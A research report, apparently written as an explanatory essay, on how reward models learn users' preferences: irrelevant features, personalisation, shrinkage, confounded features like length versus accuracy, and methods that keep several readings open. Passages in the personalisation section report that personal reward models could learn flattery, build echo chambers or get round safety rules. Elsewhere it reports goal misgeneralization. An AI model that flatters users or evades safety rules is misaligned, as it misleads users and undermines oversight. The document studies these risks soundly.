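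However, Thoma thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's framework escapes the dilemma if it starts from desires about features instead of a complete ranking of options. A cafeteria customer may want a snack that is tasty, healthy and cheap without having decided how much each matters. If three snacks each lack one of these features, the customer may pick whichever is at eye level. None of these choices has to be a mistake, because the customer's desires allow more than one way of weighing the features. Leaving the snacks unranked then accurately describes what the customer wants. But if the customer avoids liquorice wherever it is on the shelf, that is good evidence that the alternatives serve the customer's desires better.

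This defence also relies on discarding some choices as mistakes. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements about what someone wants for its own sake from indirect judgements about how to get it. Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. Her direct judgement about fruit is fine, but her indirect judgement about the boxes is mistaken, so an analyst should ignore her choice when deciding which box is better for her.

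Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, grants that leaving conflicts unranked does not require an inner rational agent, and that the correction in Norma's case may be unobjectionable. He objects to harder corrections, such as one in an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim helped to run. People valued the same investment described by its final payout (for example, $100 becomes $201 after twelve years) and by its rate of return (6% a year for twelve years). When people who did not understand compound interest gave the two descriptions different values, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the payout and the rate of return are like two languages for the same cash flow, and that neither is more correct.

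He also doubts that the desires in Thoma's account are stable enough to build on, because what matters to people may depend on what they are thinking about at the moment. This is a serious problem for reconstructing a person's ideal choice. It is less serious for the unambiguous choice rule, which ranks fewer options when shifting desires lead to shifting choices.

That narrows the dispute to how much evidence an analyst needs before discarding a choice, and Thoma already argues for a high standard. The case for the researchers' correction is stronger than Sugden's comparison with languages suggests, because people who cannot convert a rate into a payout do not know how much money they will receive. But failing a test of compound interest does not show which value they would settle on after learning the conversion. Explaining the conversion and seeing whether they revise one value to match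 the other would provide better evidence.

A developer could do the same with length by telling people when half of a long answer repeats the other half. If the accountant chose the long answer and then changes his mind, his original choice was probably a mistake. If the learner still wants the long answer because the repetition helps, the developer has no comparable reason to discard that choice. *The econ within or the econ above* defends reconstructing preferences by appealing to how a person's attitudes should fit together, rather than to an inner agent's hidden reasoning. That would answer the psychological objection, but an analyst would still need evidence about which attitude to change when two conflict.

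### Who should draw the line?

The user is the obvious candidate, because the question concerns what the user values. *Goal completion*, a blog post about inferring preferences, imagines a pilot who unknowingly flies faster when Wagner is playing. A system could offer to tell the pilot during planning what music will be on. A pilot who wanted to match speed to music would find this useful, while one unaware of the influence would see no point in it. The system could then describe the pattern and ask whether the pilot endorses it. The pilot might still misdescribe the influence, for example by blaming opera in general when only Wagner has the effect.

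People's judgements about their own choices are also less final than they seem. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is another choice, made under its own conditions. Asking the student on Sunday whether the Sunday or Wednesday request should count will only produce another Sunday opinion, and asking about that opinion raises the same problem again, with no natural end. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of questions, that people often fail to see their own biases, and that some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. A user's second-order judgement is therefore good evidence if it stays the same when the question is reworded and the user learns new information, and weak evidence otherwise.

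Developers cannot avoid making some of these decisions. A developer has to put one answer first, just as the person who runs a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The delegation test supports treating the effect of position as irrelevant, and developers can randomise the order without taking a view about which answer is better. They have no such support for treating the effect of length as irrelevant.

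Experts can help when people want the same thing and differ only in what they know. Goldin and Reck describe earlier research that used the choices of knowledgeable people as a guide to what everyone else would want. For example, an accountant is well placed to judge which of two loan calculations is right, but not how much explanation someone else needs.

A rule that leaves conflicts between choices unresolved avoids giving anyone the authority to settle them, and it is hard to fault when there is little evidence. But someone still has to decide what counts as a condition and which choices are mistakes. The rule can also leave too much open. Bernheim and Rangel concede that counting every conceivable situation might make choices useless as a guide. And an assistant has to give some answer even when the rule ranks no answer first.

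According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, existing approaches differ mainly in whether they infer what is good for people by requiring preferences to stay the same across contexts or by treating the consumer as sovereign. For an assistant, it seems better to decide separately for each influence who can rule it irrelevant. Developers have good grounds for discounting the effect of an answer's position on the screen, and experts have good grounds for discounting a preference that rests on a factual error. If a user understands both answers and still prefers the longer one, neither group has good grounds for overruling that preference, and the user's own judgement should carry the most weight. If that judgement changes with the wording of the question, it is more accurate to leave the conflict unresolved than to accept the user's latest reply.

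## When is a feature irrelevant to one user and central to another?

To decide from users' own judgements whether length matters, a developer has to know which features users disagree about. A first check is to measure the average weight users put on each feature and how much that weight varies between users.

Suppose each user scores answers by a weighted sum of their features. For user u,

P(A over B) = σ(Σ_j w_uj · d_j),

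where d_j is how much more of feature j answer A has than answer B, and w_uj is the weight that u puts on that feature. Across users, the weight on feature j has a mean μ_j and a variance τ_j².

| Mean weight | Variance across users | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The feature moves hardly anyone's choices |
| Near zero | Large | The feature looks irrelevant on average but is decisive for some users |
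| Far from zero | Small | The feature pulls nearly everyone the same way |
| Far from zero | Large | Most users lean one way, and a minority may lean the other |

Suppose half of an assistant's users are learners who put a weight of 2 on length, and the other half want brevity and put a weight of −2 on it. The mean weight is 0 and the variance is 4. When two answers differ only by one unit of length, the learners choose the longer one 88% of the time and the other users choose it 12% of the time, so the longer answer wins half of all comparisons. A developer who looks only at the average will drop length from the model, although it strongly affects every user's choices.

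A small mean and a small variance are good evidence that a developer can ignore a feature. But, like a low level of persistent disagreement, they can hide a very small group that needs it. If 3 users in 1,000 rely on screen readers and cannot use tables, a panel of 200 annotators is more likely than not to include none of them.

The variance must also describe users' true weights, not their estimated weights. If each user's estimate has a sampling variance of 1, the estimates will have a variance of τ_j² + 1 across users. Even users with identical weights would then appear to disagree, so a developer has to subtract the sampling variance first.

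Even a precise, stable weight does not prove that the user values the feature. Suppose the accountant puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length, but the model includes only length. If the differences in accuracy and length are in standard units and have a correlation of 0.5, the accountant's fitted weight on length will be about 0.7, and more comparisons of the same kind will not correct it. The weight helps predict the accountant's choices even though the accountant does not care about length. A user who is swayed by flattery without valuing it would also have a stable weight on flattery.

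### How other users' preferences can erase one user's

Few people make enough comparisons for a precise estimate of their weights, so many methods pull each user's estimate towards the population mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the true weights follow a bell curve and a user's estimate is ŵ, the best guess at that user's true weight is approximately

μ + k(ŵ − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

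Here n is the number of comparisons the user has made, and s²/n is the sampling variance of the estimate. For example, a user might have an estimated weight on length of 2, with a sampling variance of 1, in a population whose mean weight is 0.

| Variance across users (τ²) | Share of the estimate kept (k) | Weight after shrinkage | Predicted chance of choosing an answer one unit longer |
|---|---|---|---|
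| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 83% |

The user made the same choices in both cases. Without shrinkage, the model would predict 88%. In the population where people differ little, this user would need to make 16 times as many comparisons for the model to estimate a weight of 1.6.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across users, but it can increase the error for users with a rare, strong preference. Suppose 5% of users put a weight of 2 on length and everyone else puts 0 on it, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.19. If a user's estimate has a sampling variance of 1, a bell-curve prior with that mean and variance shrinks an estimate of 2 to about 0.4. That much shrinkage is reasonable at first, because there is a 72% chance that a user with an estimate of 2 doesn't care about length and got that estimate by luck.

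With four times as much data, the chance of such luck falls below 1%, but the bell-curve prior still shrinks the estimate to 0.92, whereas a prior that allows for two types of user would give 1.99. The error that remains with more data therefore comes from the shape of the prior, which models a small group with a strong preference as the tail of a population with mild ones.

### What the weights look like in real data

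*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights in widely used preference data sets. Its method identifies features from the data, whereas most earlier work tested features that researchers already suspected, such as length or flattery.

The method first converts the two answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with as few components as possible, then expresses each difference using about 4 of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature, for example "uses emojis". The researchers discard names that do not match the feature's strength in other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each remaining feature affects choices when length is held fixed.

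The researchers applied the method to seven data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored an average of 0.67 at predicting choices, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model. The researchers also checked the features against 5,000 written explanations by annotators. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive ones.

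The same feature often had opposite effects in different data sets. Informal language raised a comment's predicted win rate by 7 percentage points on Reddit, and LM Arena users also liked an informal tone. But in PRISM, where people discussed values and contentious topics with chatbots, participants disliked informality more than any other feature compared across data sets. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points on LM Arena, where users often chose an unsafe answer instead. In HH-RLHF, a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, however, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

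A developer who mixes these data sets could end up with a weight near zero on informality, even though informality matters in most of them. But the data sets also differ in their questions, answers and how people gave their judgements, so the conflicts alone do not show that the people had different values.

The effect of formatting was more consistent across data sets. Structured answers generally beat plain paragraphs, and headings, lists and bold text gained 19 points on LM Arena. But individual annotators disagreed about formatting in Community Alignment, a data set that records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each annotator, then estimated the mean and spread of the annotators' true weights after allowing for sampling error. The table shows some of the features with the largest and smallest spreads.

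| Feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation across annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Personal emotions and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

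The feature for outdoor activities seems to influence hardly anyone's choices. Even annotators two standard deviations from the mean would choose an answer with one standard unit more of it between 46% and 53% of the time. Annotators differ much more on prose. Most dislike it, but the model estimates that 18% prefer it to lists.

None of the five most divisive features in Movva and colleagues' data had a mean near zero. Mostly, a clear majority preferred one side and a minority preferred the other. Features that divide users but average out to near zero may still exist elsewhere, since this is one data set and a short list of features. For now, there is better evidence that averaging overrides minority preferences than that it hides a feature altogether.

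The weight on sustainability shows why developers should not treat these weights as measures of people's values. Mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that people rejected these answers mainly because sustainability had little to do with their questions. A reward model trained on these choices could wrongly penalise sustainability where it is relevant. The weight also varied with annotators' politics, so it may partly reflect their values.

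To test personalisation, the researchers fitted a shared model to annotators who had made few choices, then estimated a personal weight on prose for each of the others. Each estimate used up to 16 of the annotator's conversations and a normal prior centred on the shared weight. Prediction on the remaining conversations improved by up to 1.1%, and choosing conversations whose answers differed most in format helped when the estimate used only a few. The gain is small, but it is averaged over all these annotators, including the many whose tastes match the shared model. Community Alignment has too little data per person to estimate many personal weights at once.

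### Learning one user's weights from a few choices

Other methods take the same approach with features that a network learns from everyone's choices. They then keep the features fixed and fit only the weights for a new user. Fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, which needs far less data than training a new reward model.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested this plan on 120 simulated raters who judged answers by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. In one test, the researchers drew raters around pairs of exactly opposite preferences, so the expected weight on every feature was zero but the weights varied widely between raters. The pooled reward model did no better than chance, while the model with personal weights did about as well as it had with raters who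 mostly agreed. When raters mostly agreed, personal weights helped little for two of the three new users, because the majority view already predicted their choices reasonably well.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) arranges the preference data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, then splits it into user weights and shared features. The split is not unique. Suppose a user's score is 2 × accuracy + 0 × length. This equals 1 × (accuracy + length) + 1 × (accuracy − length), so a model that learned these two combined features would fit the choices equally well and give each a weight of 1. A zero weight on a learned feature therefore means little until someone has worked out what the feature represents.

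The method penalises large user weights, which stabilises training and shrinks the weights towards zero. It needs different people to judge the same pairs, which few data sets provide. The researchers therefore learned the features from language models simulating 84 users with different tastes, and tested the features on 28 volunteers.

*PAL* (2025), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, represents each user as a mix of a few typical users, in positive proportions that add up to 1. This makes it easy to place a new user, but the model cannot represent anyone more extreme than the typical users. If the only two typical users have weights of 2 and −2 on length, the model will assign a person whose true weight is 5 a weight of at most 2.

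In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use a set of small reward models, or "experts", and a router that weights them according to the request. Ordinary training produces experts that behave almost identically, so the researchers added penalties that make the router use few experts at a time but all of them overall, and that keep the experts' scores uncorrelated. To adapt to a new preference, they change only the router. In one controlled test, the approach lowered general accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

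| Method | Source of the preferences | Data for each new user or preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated raters | 30 comparisons | Picked a better answer than the pooled model 66% of the time for one user, ignoring ties |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 comparisons | Volunteers chose the personalised answer over GPT-4o's default 67% of the time |
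| Chen and colleagues | Labels based on summary length | 10 comparisons | 92% accuracy for new users, against 55% for earlier methods |
| Wang and colleagues | Attributes such as humour or scientific rigour | 50 comparisons | Accuracy rose by 25.8 points, against 9.6 with ordinary experts |

These results use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The largest gains come from preferences that researchers constructed, in which a single feature or attribute decides each choice. When Wang and colleagues moved from attributes to a benchmark of user-level preferences, the gain fell to 2.5 points, although the ordinary experts lost accuracy.

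The volunteers' 67% (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%) is the most direct evidence that personal weights can help real people. However, the comparison was with default answers, not with answers personalised for somebody else, so some of the improvement could come from changes that most of the volunteers would have liked. Swapping the volunteers' profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on having the right person's weights.

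### When relevance depends on the situation

One person's weights may also change from one request to the next. A user may want every step of a loan calculation but only a one-line answer about a train time. If the user's weight on length is 2 for calculations and −2 for train times, and both kinds of question are equally common, the average is 0, and the user will look indifferent to length even with unlimited data.

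*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates what a person prefers from how much a feature matters in a given situation. In its example, a robot works near a stove. The person's preference for safety over speed stays the same, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The method replaces each raw feature with a "calibrated" one that accounts for the situation, then learns one fixed weight for each calibrated feature.

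To learn the calibration, the robot asks about one feature at a time, such as distance from the stove. It shows the person two situations and asks in which one it better respects that feature. The person can answer that the two are equal, which is correct whenever the stove is off. Ordinary preference questions then determine the weights. In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many of these preference questions as methods that learned preference and context together. With only 5 to 10 of them, it was up to 15% more accurate. All the methods had already received the same number of questions in the first stage, typically 100 or 300.

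The approach would save the most effort if people agreed about when a feature matters, because a developer could then learn the calibration once and reuse it for everyone. In a small study, twelve people taught the robot their own views. For distance from a person when the robot carries a sharp utensil, six participants shared a general pattern and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and five each had their own. A shared calibration would therefore be a useful starting point, but many users would need to correct it.

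In the simulations, the calibrated features sometimes failed to learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The researchers attribute this to random questions that did not cover important situations. A developer who wants to know when a feature is irrelevant has to deliberately collect comparisons from those situations.

Language can supply some of this information more cheaply. In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues teach a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration in which the arm swings wide could mean that the user wants it to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or simply move in curves. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" rules out most of these readings. A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant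 (m_j = 0). Training then adds a penalty,

Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(scene with number j changed) − r(scene)|,

which discourages the reward r from responding to anything marked irrelevant.

This "soft" mask made the learned rewards up to 15% more accurate than using the instruction without a mask. On average, the method without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. The researchers also tried a "hard" mask, which deletes the irrelevant numbers. It worked well when they supplied the correct mask and poorly when the language model wrote it, because the learned reward could not depend on a number that the language model had wrongly deleted. With a soft mask, enough demonstrations can outweigh the penalty.

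Vague instructions led to many such mistakes. When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", 53% of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were relevant, and it missed 9% of the relevant ones. The researchers then had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the user had left unsaid. This raised the 53% to 71%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose to about 12%.

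These experiments involved a few objects and a short list of possible preferences. A request to an assistant leaves much more unsaid. A learner who types "How do I work out the monthly payment?" does not mention how long the answer should be, and a mask based only on that question might mark length as irrelevant. People often leave out what they take for granted, so the omission of a feature is weak evidence that it does not matter.

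### Asking users what does not matter

A system could instead ask each user which features matter. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) did this in an early user study in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, arguing that a designer cannot know in advance which features each user considers irrelevant. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the right movement, and the system looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot move that way, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one. It shows the owner this change and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of many materials and uses them to train the robot to treat all the mugs alike.

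Seeing the alternative scene helped people identify the relevant features. In a pilot study, five people tried without it, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses across three simulated environments, and they identified the feature behind a failure much more accurately after seeing the alternative. The questions were partly about why the robot had failed, which is harder for people to know than what they want. Even so, the result is a reason not to hand users a list of features and ask them to tick the irrelevant ones.

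Participants also had to judge whether a feature was relevant to a goal. When the goal was to reach the blue object, for example, they had to reject an alternative in which the object was red. They did so 79% of the time. In the other 21%, the system would have learned to ignore something essential to the task. The researchers assigned the goals, so the study does not show how well people judge relevance to their own goals, which they may know better but find harder to put into words.

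The equivalent for the learner would be to show the learner the same explanation with and without its intermediate steps and ask whether the difference matters. This is better than asking "Do you care about length?" because the learner may care about the steps but not the number of words.

### Should every feature be personal?

A personal reward model can learn a user's biases as easily as their values. If a user tends to choose whichever answer agrees with them, the model will give agreement a high weight, and the assistant will agree with that user more than it does with anyone else. In a pooled model, other people's choices would dilute the bias. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalisation could encourage flattery and create echo chambers, and Wang and colleagues add that a model fitted too closely to one person could get round safety rules or reinforce addictive use. Neither group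 measured these effects.

The mean-and-variance test does not prevent a system from personalising flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred a more sycophantic answer about half the time. Either flattery hardly affects anyone's choices, or some people are drawn to it while others dislike it. In the second case, its effect on choices would have a mean near zero and a large variance across people, which would make flattery look like an ideal feature to personalise.

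Movva and colleagues respond by restricting which features can vary between users. A developer lists the features on which users differ, personalises only those they judge low-risk, and keeps the shared weight for the rest. They personalised formatting but not political or value-laden features. This safeguard is sensible, and the 1.1% improvement shows that personalising a single permitted feature can help somewhat.

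The restriction works less well if the permitted feature is correlated with a forbidden one. Suppose a user chooses flattering answers, with a true weight of 2 on flattery and 0 on prose, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. If only the weight on prose may change, it will rise to about 0.7, by the same arithmetic that gave the accountant a false weight on length. The assistant will write more prose for this user, and some extra flattery may come with it. The restriction limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, so a developer would still need to check whether the personalised answers had become more flattering.

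The restriction also requires features that people can name. Barreto and colleagues suggest constraining the features or their weights, but one of their learned features could combine tone, length and agreement. They also point out that the language model can be a safeguard, because a personal reward model used only to choose among accurate answers cannot select a false one. That protection disappears if the developer then trains the language model on the personal reward.

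Restricting a feature to a shared weight most harms users whose preference about it is unusual. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred practical details to cultural or spiritual reflections, but their weights varied in a way that was related to their politics. Someone planning a pilgrimage may want those reflections more than anything else in the answer, but with the shared weight they get what the majority wants. A developer could follow such a preference when the user asks for it, without inferring it from past choices. The pilgrim would then get a suitable answer, and the system would not build a religious or political profile from choices that may have had other causes.

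## How can a model keep several readings of the data open?

The accountant, who puts a weight of 2 on accuracy alone, and the learner, who puts a weight of 2 on length alone, both chose the long answer 88% of the time. Suppose a new user makes the same choices, and in every pair one answer is both one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the other. The reading that this user cares only about accuracy then fits the choices as well as the reading that they care only about length.

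A Bayesian analyst gives each reading a probability and updates it with

odds after = odds before × P(choices | accuracy reading) / P(choices | length reading).

Each choice of the long answer multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.88, and each choice of the short one by 0.12/0.12, so an analyst who starts at 50–50 will still be at 50–50 after a million comparisons.

The same happens if the analyst allows any pair of weights. Suppose each weight has an independent bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Unlimited data of this kind show that the weights add up to 2 but give no information about their difference. The estimate for each weight is then 1, with a standard deviation of 1.4 that never shrinks.

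An ordinary fitted model has only one set of weights. If training favours small weights, they will be 1 and 1, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Given a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, this model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The analyst with two readings also gives each 50%, but that figure is an average of 88% and 12%, and a few relevant choices would change it a lot. The fitted model's 50% describes a user who is indifferent between the two answers. In this report, early collapse means settling on one account before the data can distinguish it from the alternatives.

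### Where early collapse happens

A model can lose alternative readings because of how its labels are made. If 7 of 10 annotators choose answer A, the majority label is A, just as it would be if all 10 had chosen it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Judging with Confidence* that language models trained as judges on such labels lose minority views by construction. If the penalty for a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability of A and each annotator's choice (1 for A, 0 otherwise), then in the 7-of-10 case a judge that reports 100% has an average penalty of 0.30, while one that reports 70% averages 0.21.

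Keeping every label does not help if the model gives each answer only one score. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a minority of learners, the pooled scores differed by 0.07, but a population with no strong views could produce the same difference.

Training can also favor one confounded feature over another for reasons unrelated to the user. Suppose the model's input measures length in units half the size, so that the long answer leads by 1 on accuracy and 2 on length. The smallest weights that fit the choices, by sum of squares, are then 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for length, and length supplies 1.6 of the score gap of 2. If training instead penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, length supplies the whole gap.

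Neural networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn, which is known as simplicity bias. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of the images show a thin drain that doctors use to treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not been treated yet. For a reward model, a response's length is probably much easier to learn than its accuracy.

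*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often missed the coin and ran to the end. The agent failed less often when they varied the coin's position during training.

Removing a feature from the model's internal representation makes the collapse permanent. A reward model with a weight of zero on length can still learn a different weight, but if a developer has deleted length from the activations, two answers that differ only in length will always get the same score. A prior probability of zero has the same effect, because no amount of data can raise it. If the length reading is true and starts at 1 in 1,000 instead, about five comparisons between long wrong answers and short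 right ones would typically bring it to even odds.

Finally, optimisation can turn a tentative score into fixed behaviour. A language model trained to maximise accuracy plus length will write longer answers even if the developer knows the weight on length is a guess. If the language model also writes the answers for the next round of comparisons and rarely produces a short one, the new data will contain little that could correct the guess.

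### What different methods keep open

Several methods delay collapse, but they represent different things, and most were not designed for confounded features.

| Method | What it represents | Can it hold both the accuracy and length readings? |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior over rewards | A probability for each reward function | Yes, if the prior includes both |
| Ensemble | Several fitted reward models | Only if something keeps its members apart |
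| Latent variable for each user | A range of possible tastes for one user | Only if other users' choices separate accuracy from length |
| Judge calibrated to a distribution | The share of people who would choose each answer | No, because both readings predict 88% |
| Diverse predictors | Models that agree on judged pairs and differ on others | Yes, given unjudged pairs that separate accuracy from length |
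| Pareto-optimal set | Rewards or policies that each suit some group | Only by chance |

### Posteriors and ensembles

Computing an exact posterior over a large neural network is impractical, so developers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), each of five models learned from its own set of about 10,000 comparisons. The individual models matched a reference judge on 74.1% to 75.2% of new comparisons, and their average matched it on 75.7%.

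An ensemble of this kind shows how much the result depends on the sample of data and on random starting values, but it can miss a confound completely. Suppose each member starts with small random weights on accuracy and length, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every training pair has equal gaps in accuracy and length, so training moves both weights by the same amount. The members' accuracy weights end up close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 1.4 for the posterior. The members agree because they started with nearly the same weights, so their agreement is not evidence that the data determine the accuracy weight.

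Some methods therefore add something to keep the ensemble members different from one another. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a term in the training loss that stops its ensemble from collapsing to a single solution. The term shrinks as training continues, because the risk of collapse is greatest early on, when the updates are large.

Ensembles can need little extra compute if the members share most of a network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten reward heads on one 2-billion-parameter model. Each head is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, so the ten heads have only 20,480 trainable weights in total. However, if those numbers don't encode a feature, none of the heads can use it.

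Averaging an ensemble's members can also discard the different readings it has kept. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained many heads and then reweighted them using a few labelled comparisons from a new user or task. They set each head's weight in proportion to e^(−L), where L is its total loss on those comparisons. If L counts mistakes, each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7. A single mislabelled comparison therefore cannot eliminate a good head, whereas it could if the loss had no upper limit.

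They report that the method improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, where they could compare it with full retraining, it fell short of retraining.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Retrained on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| Equal average of the heads | 66.3% | 50.9% |
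| Heads reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |

Reweighting for harmlessness closed only about 30% of the gap between the equal average and the retrained model. The researchers acknowledge that reweighting cannot recover a preference outside the range of the heads. They consider that range sufficient for the preference tasks they studied, but this result suggests it was only partly sufficient.

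The members of an ensemble can also represent different people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) chooses reward models so that the share of them favouring an answer matches the share of annotators who chose it. In many cases, two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than a single model that always picked the majority's answer. If 70% of users want a short answer, 70% of the ensemble's weight should favour it, however certain the developer is about what each user wants. In a posterior for one user, the same 70% would mean the developer is unsure what that user wants.

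### A latent variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that represents uncertainty about each user separately. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a bell curve over a vector z, which stands for that user's tastes. The reward model then scores answers using both the text and z. Training maximises

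average log P(choice | z) − κ · KL(z given the user's choices, standard bell curve),

where κ sets the penalty for moving z away from what is typical of all users. A user who has revealed little should keep a wide range of possible values of z.

The researchers simulated two types of user, one choosing the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and removed the pairs on which the types agreed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary reward model. With four types and a smaller model, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The method still outperformed the ordinary model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels it used to infer z. When they reversed half, so that the labels contained no information about the user, it did no better than the ordinary model.

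The latent variable, z, can itself collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that on data with four types of user, z became the same for everyone at every penalty strength they tried. The reward model could predict many choices from the text alone, and ignoring z reduced the penalty to zero. With a 3-billion-parameter model, variational preference learning predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, within 0.1 points of an ordinary reward model.

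To prevent this, Kim and Kim create an imaginary opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices. They train the encoder to give the user and the opposite average values of z that are opposite, with the same spread, which it cannot do if it ignores the choices. They also let z follow a more complicated distribution than a bell curve and adjust how strongly z affects the reward. Accuracy rose to 61.6%, and training took about 2% longer and used 6% more memory.

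A latent variable that varies between users is not necessarily useful. On Kim and Kim's data with two types of user, most of the original method's latent dimensions were active at the same penalty, yet it beat the ordinary reward model by only 0.1 points. Their fix added another 0.9 points. Both papers used simulated users, so it is unclear how much either version would help with real people's choices.

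These methods separate users whose choices differ. In the confounded example, a user who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about length make the same choices, so the encoder produces the same z for both. Reversing their choices does not help, because the reversed choices are also identical. The model can represent the ambiguity only if it has learned from other users that both preferences exist, and if its distribution over z is wide enough to cover both.

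### Predicting the spread of judgements

Instead of representing individual users, a judge can predict what share of people would choose each answer. Li and colleagues train language models to state this share directly. If several people have judged a pair, the model learns to reproduce their average. If only one has, the model receives a reward of

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability that people prefer answer B, and y is 1 if this person chose B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the true share, so the model can learn about disagreement without seeing two judgements of the same pair.

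With 50,000 judgements in total, collecting one on each of 50,000 prompts worked better than collecting ten on each of 5,000. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the mean squared error was 0.076 for single judgements and 0.097 for averages of ten. The training algorithms also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more prompts. Rescaling an untrained judge's confidence, a much simpler correction, reached 0.084 on that model but was further behind on another.

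The judgements came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas, so the results show that a judge can learn a simulated spread of opinion. Even calibrating a judge to real people would not separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. The judge can be perfectly calibrated at 88% on pairs where the longer answer is more accurate and still be badly wrong when the shorter answer is the accurate one.

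### Training predictors to differ

Lee, Yao and Finn address confounding directly. Their method, DivDis, trains several heads to give the right answers on labelled data while making their predictions as independent as possible on unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model. The training loss is

Σ prediction error + λ₁ · Σ mutual information between pairs of heads + λ₂ · Σ balance penalty,

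where the balance penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that reversed another's answers on the unlabelled data would disagree every time while relying on the same feature. Mutual information is high in that case too.

For a reward model, the unlabelled data would be pairs of answers that nobody has judged. Suppose the more accurate answer is the longer one in half of these pairs. A head that follows accuracy and a head that follows length will then agree on half the pairs, and knowing one head's prediction doesn't help to predict the other's. DivDis would therefore favour this combination over two heads that both add accuracy and length. Developers can easily produce many such pairs, since a language model can write both long wrong answers and short right ones.

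In one experiment, the labelled pictures showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. DivDis used 16 labels to choose between its two heads and reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble reached 34.8%, and choosing its better member raised this only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds independently of the background.

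DivDis had weaker results in a test on photographs of faces, where the confound was only partial. It reached 55.0% on the hardest group, while an existing method reached 81.1%. That method needed group labels to choose its settings, and fell to 40.6% without them.

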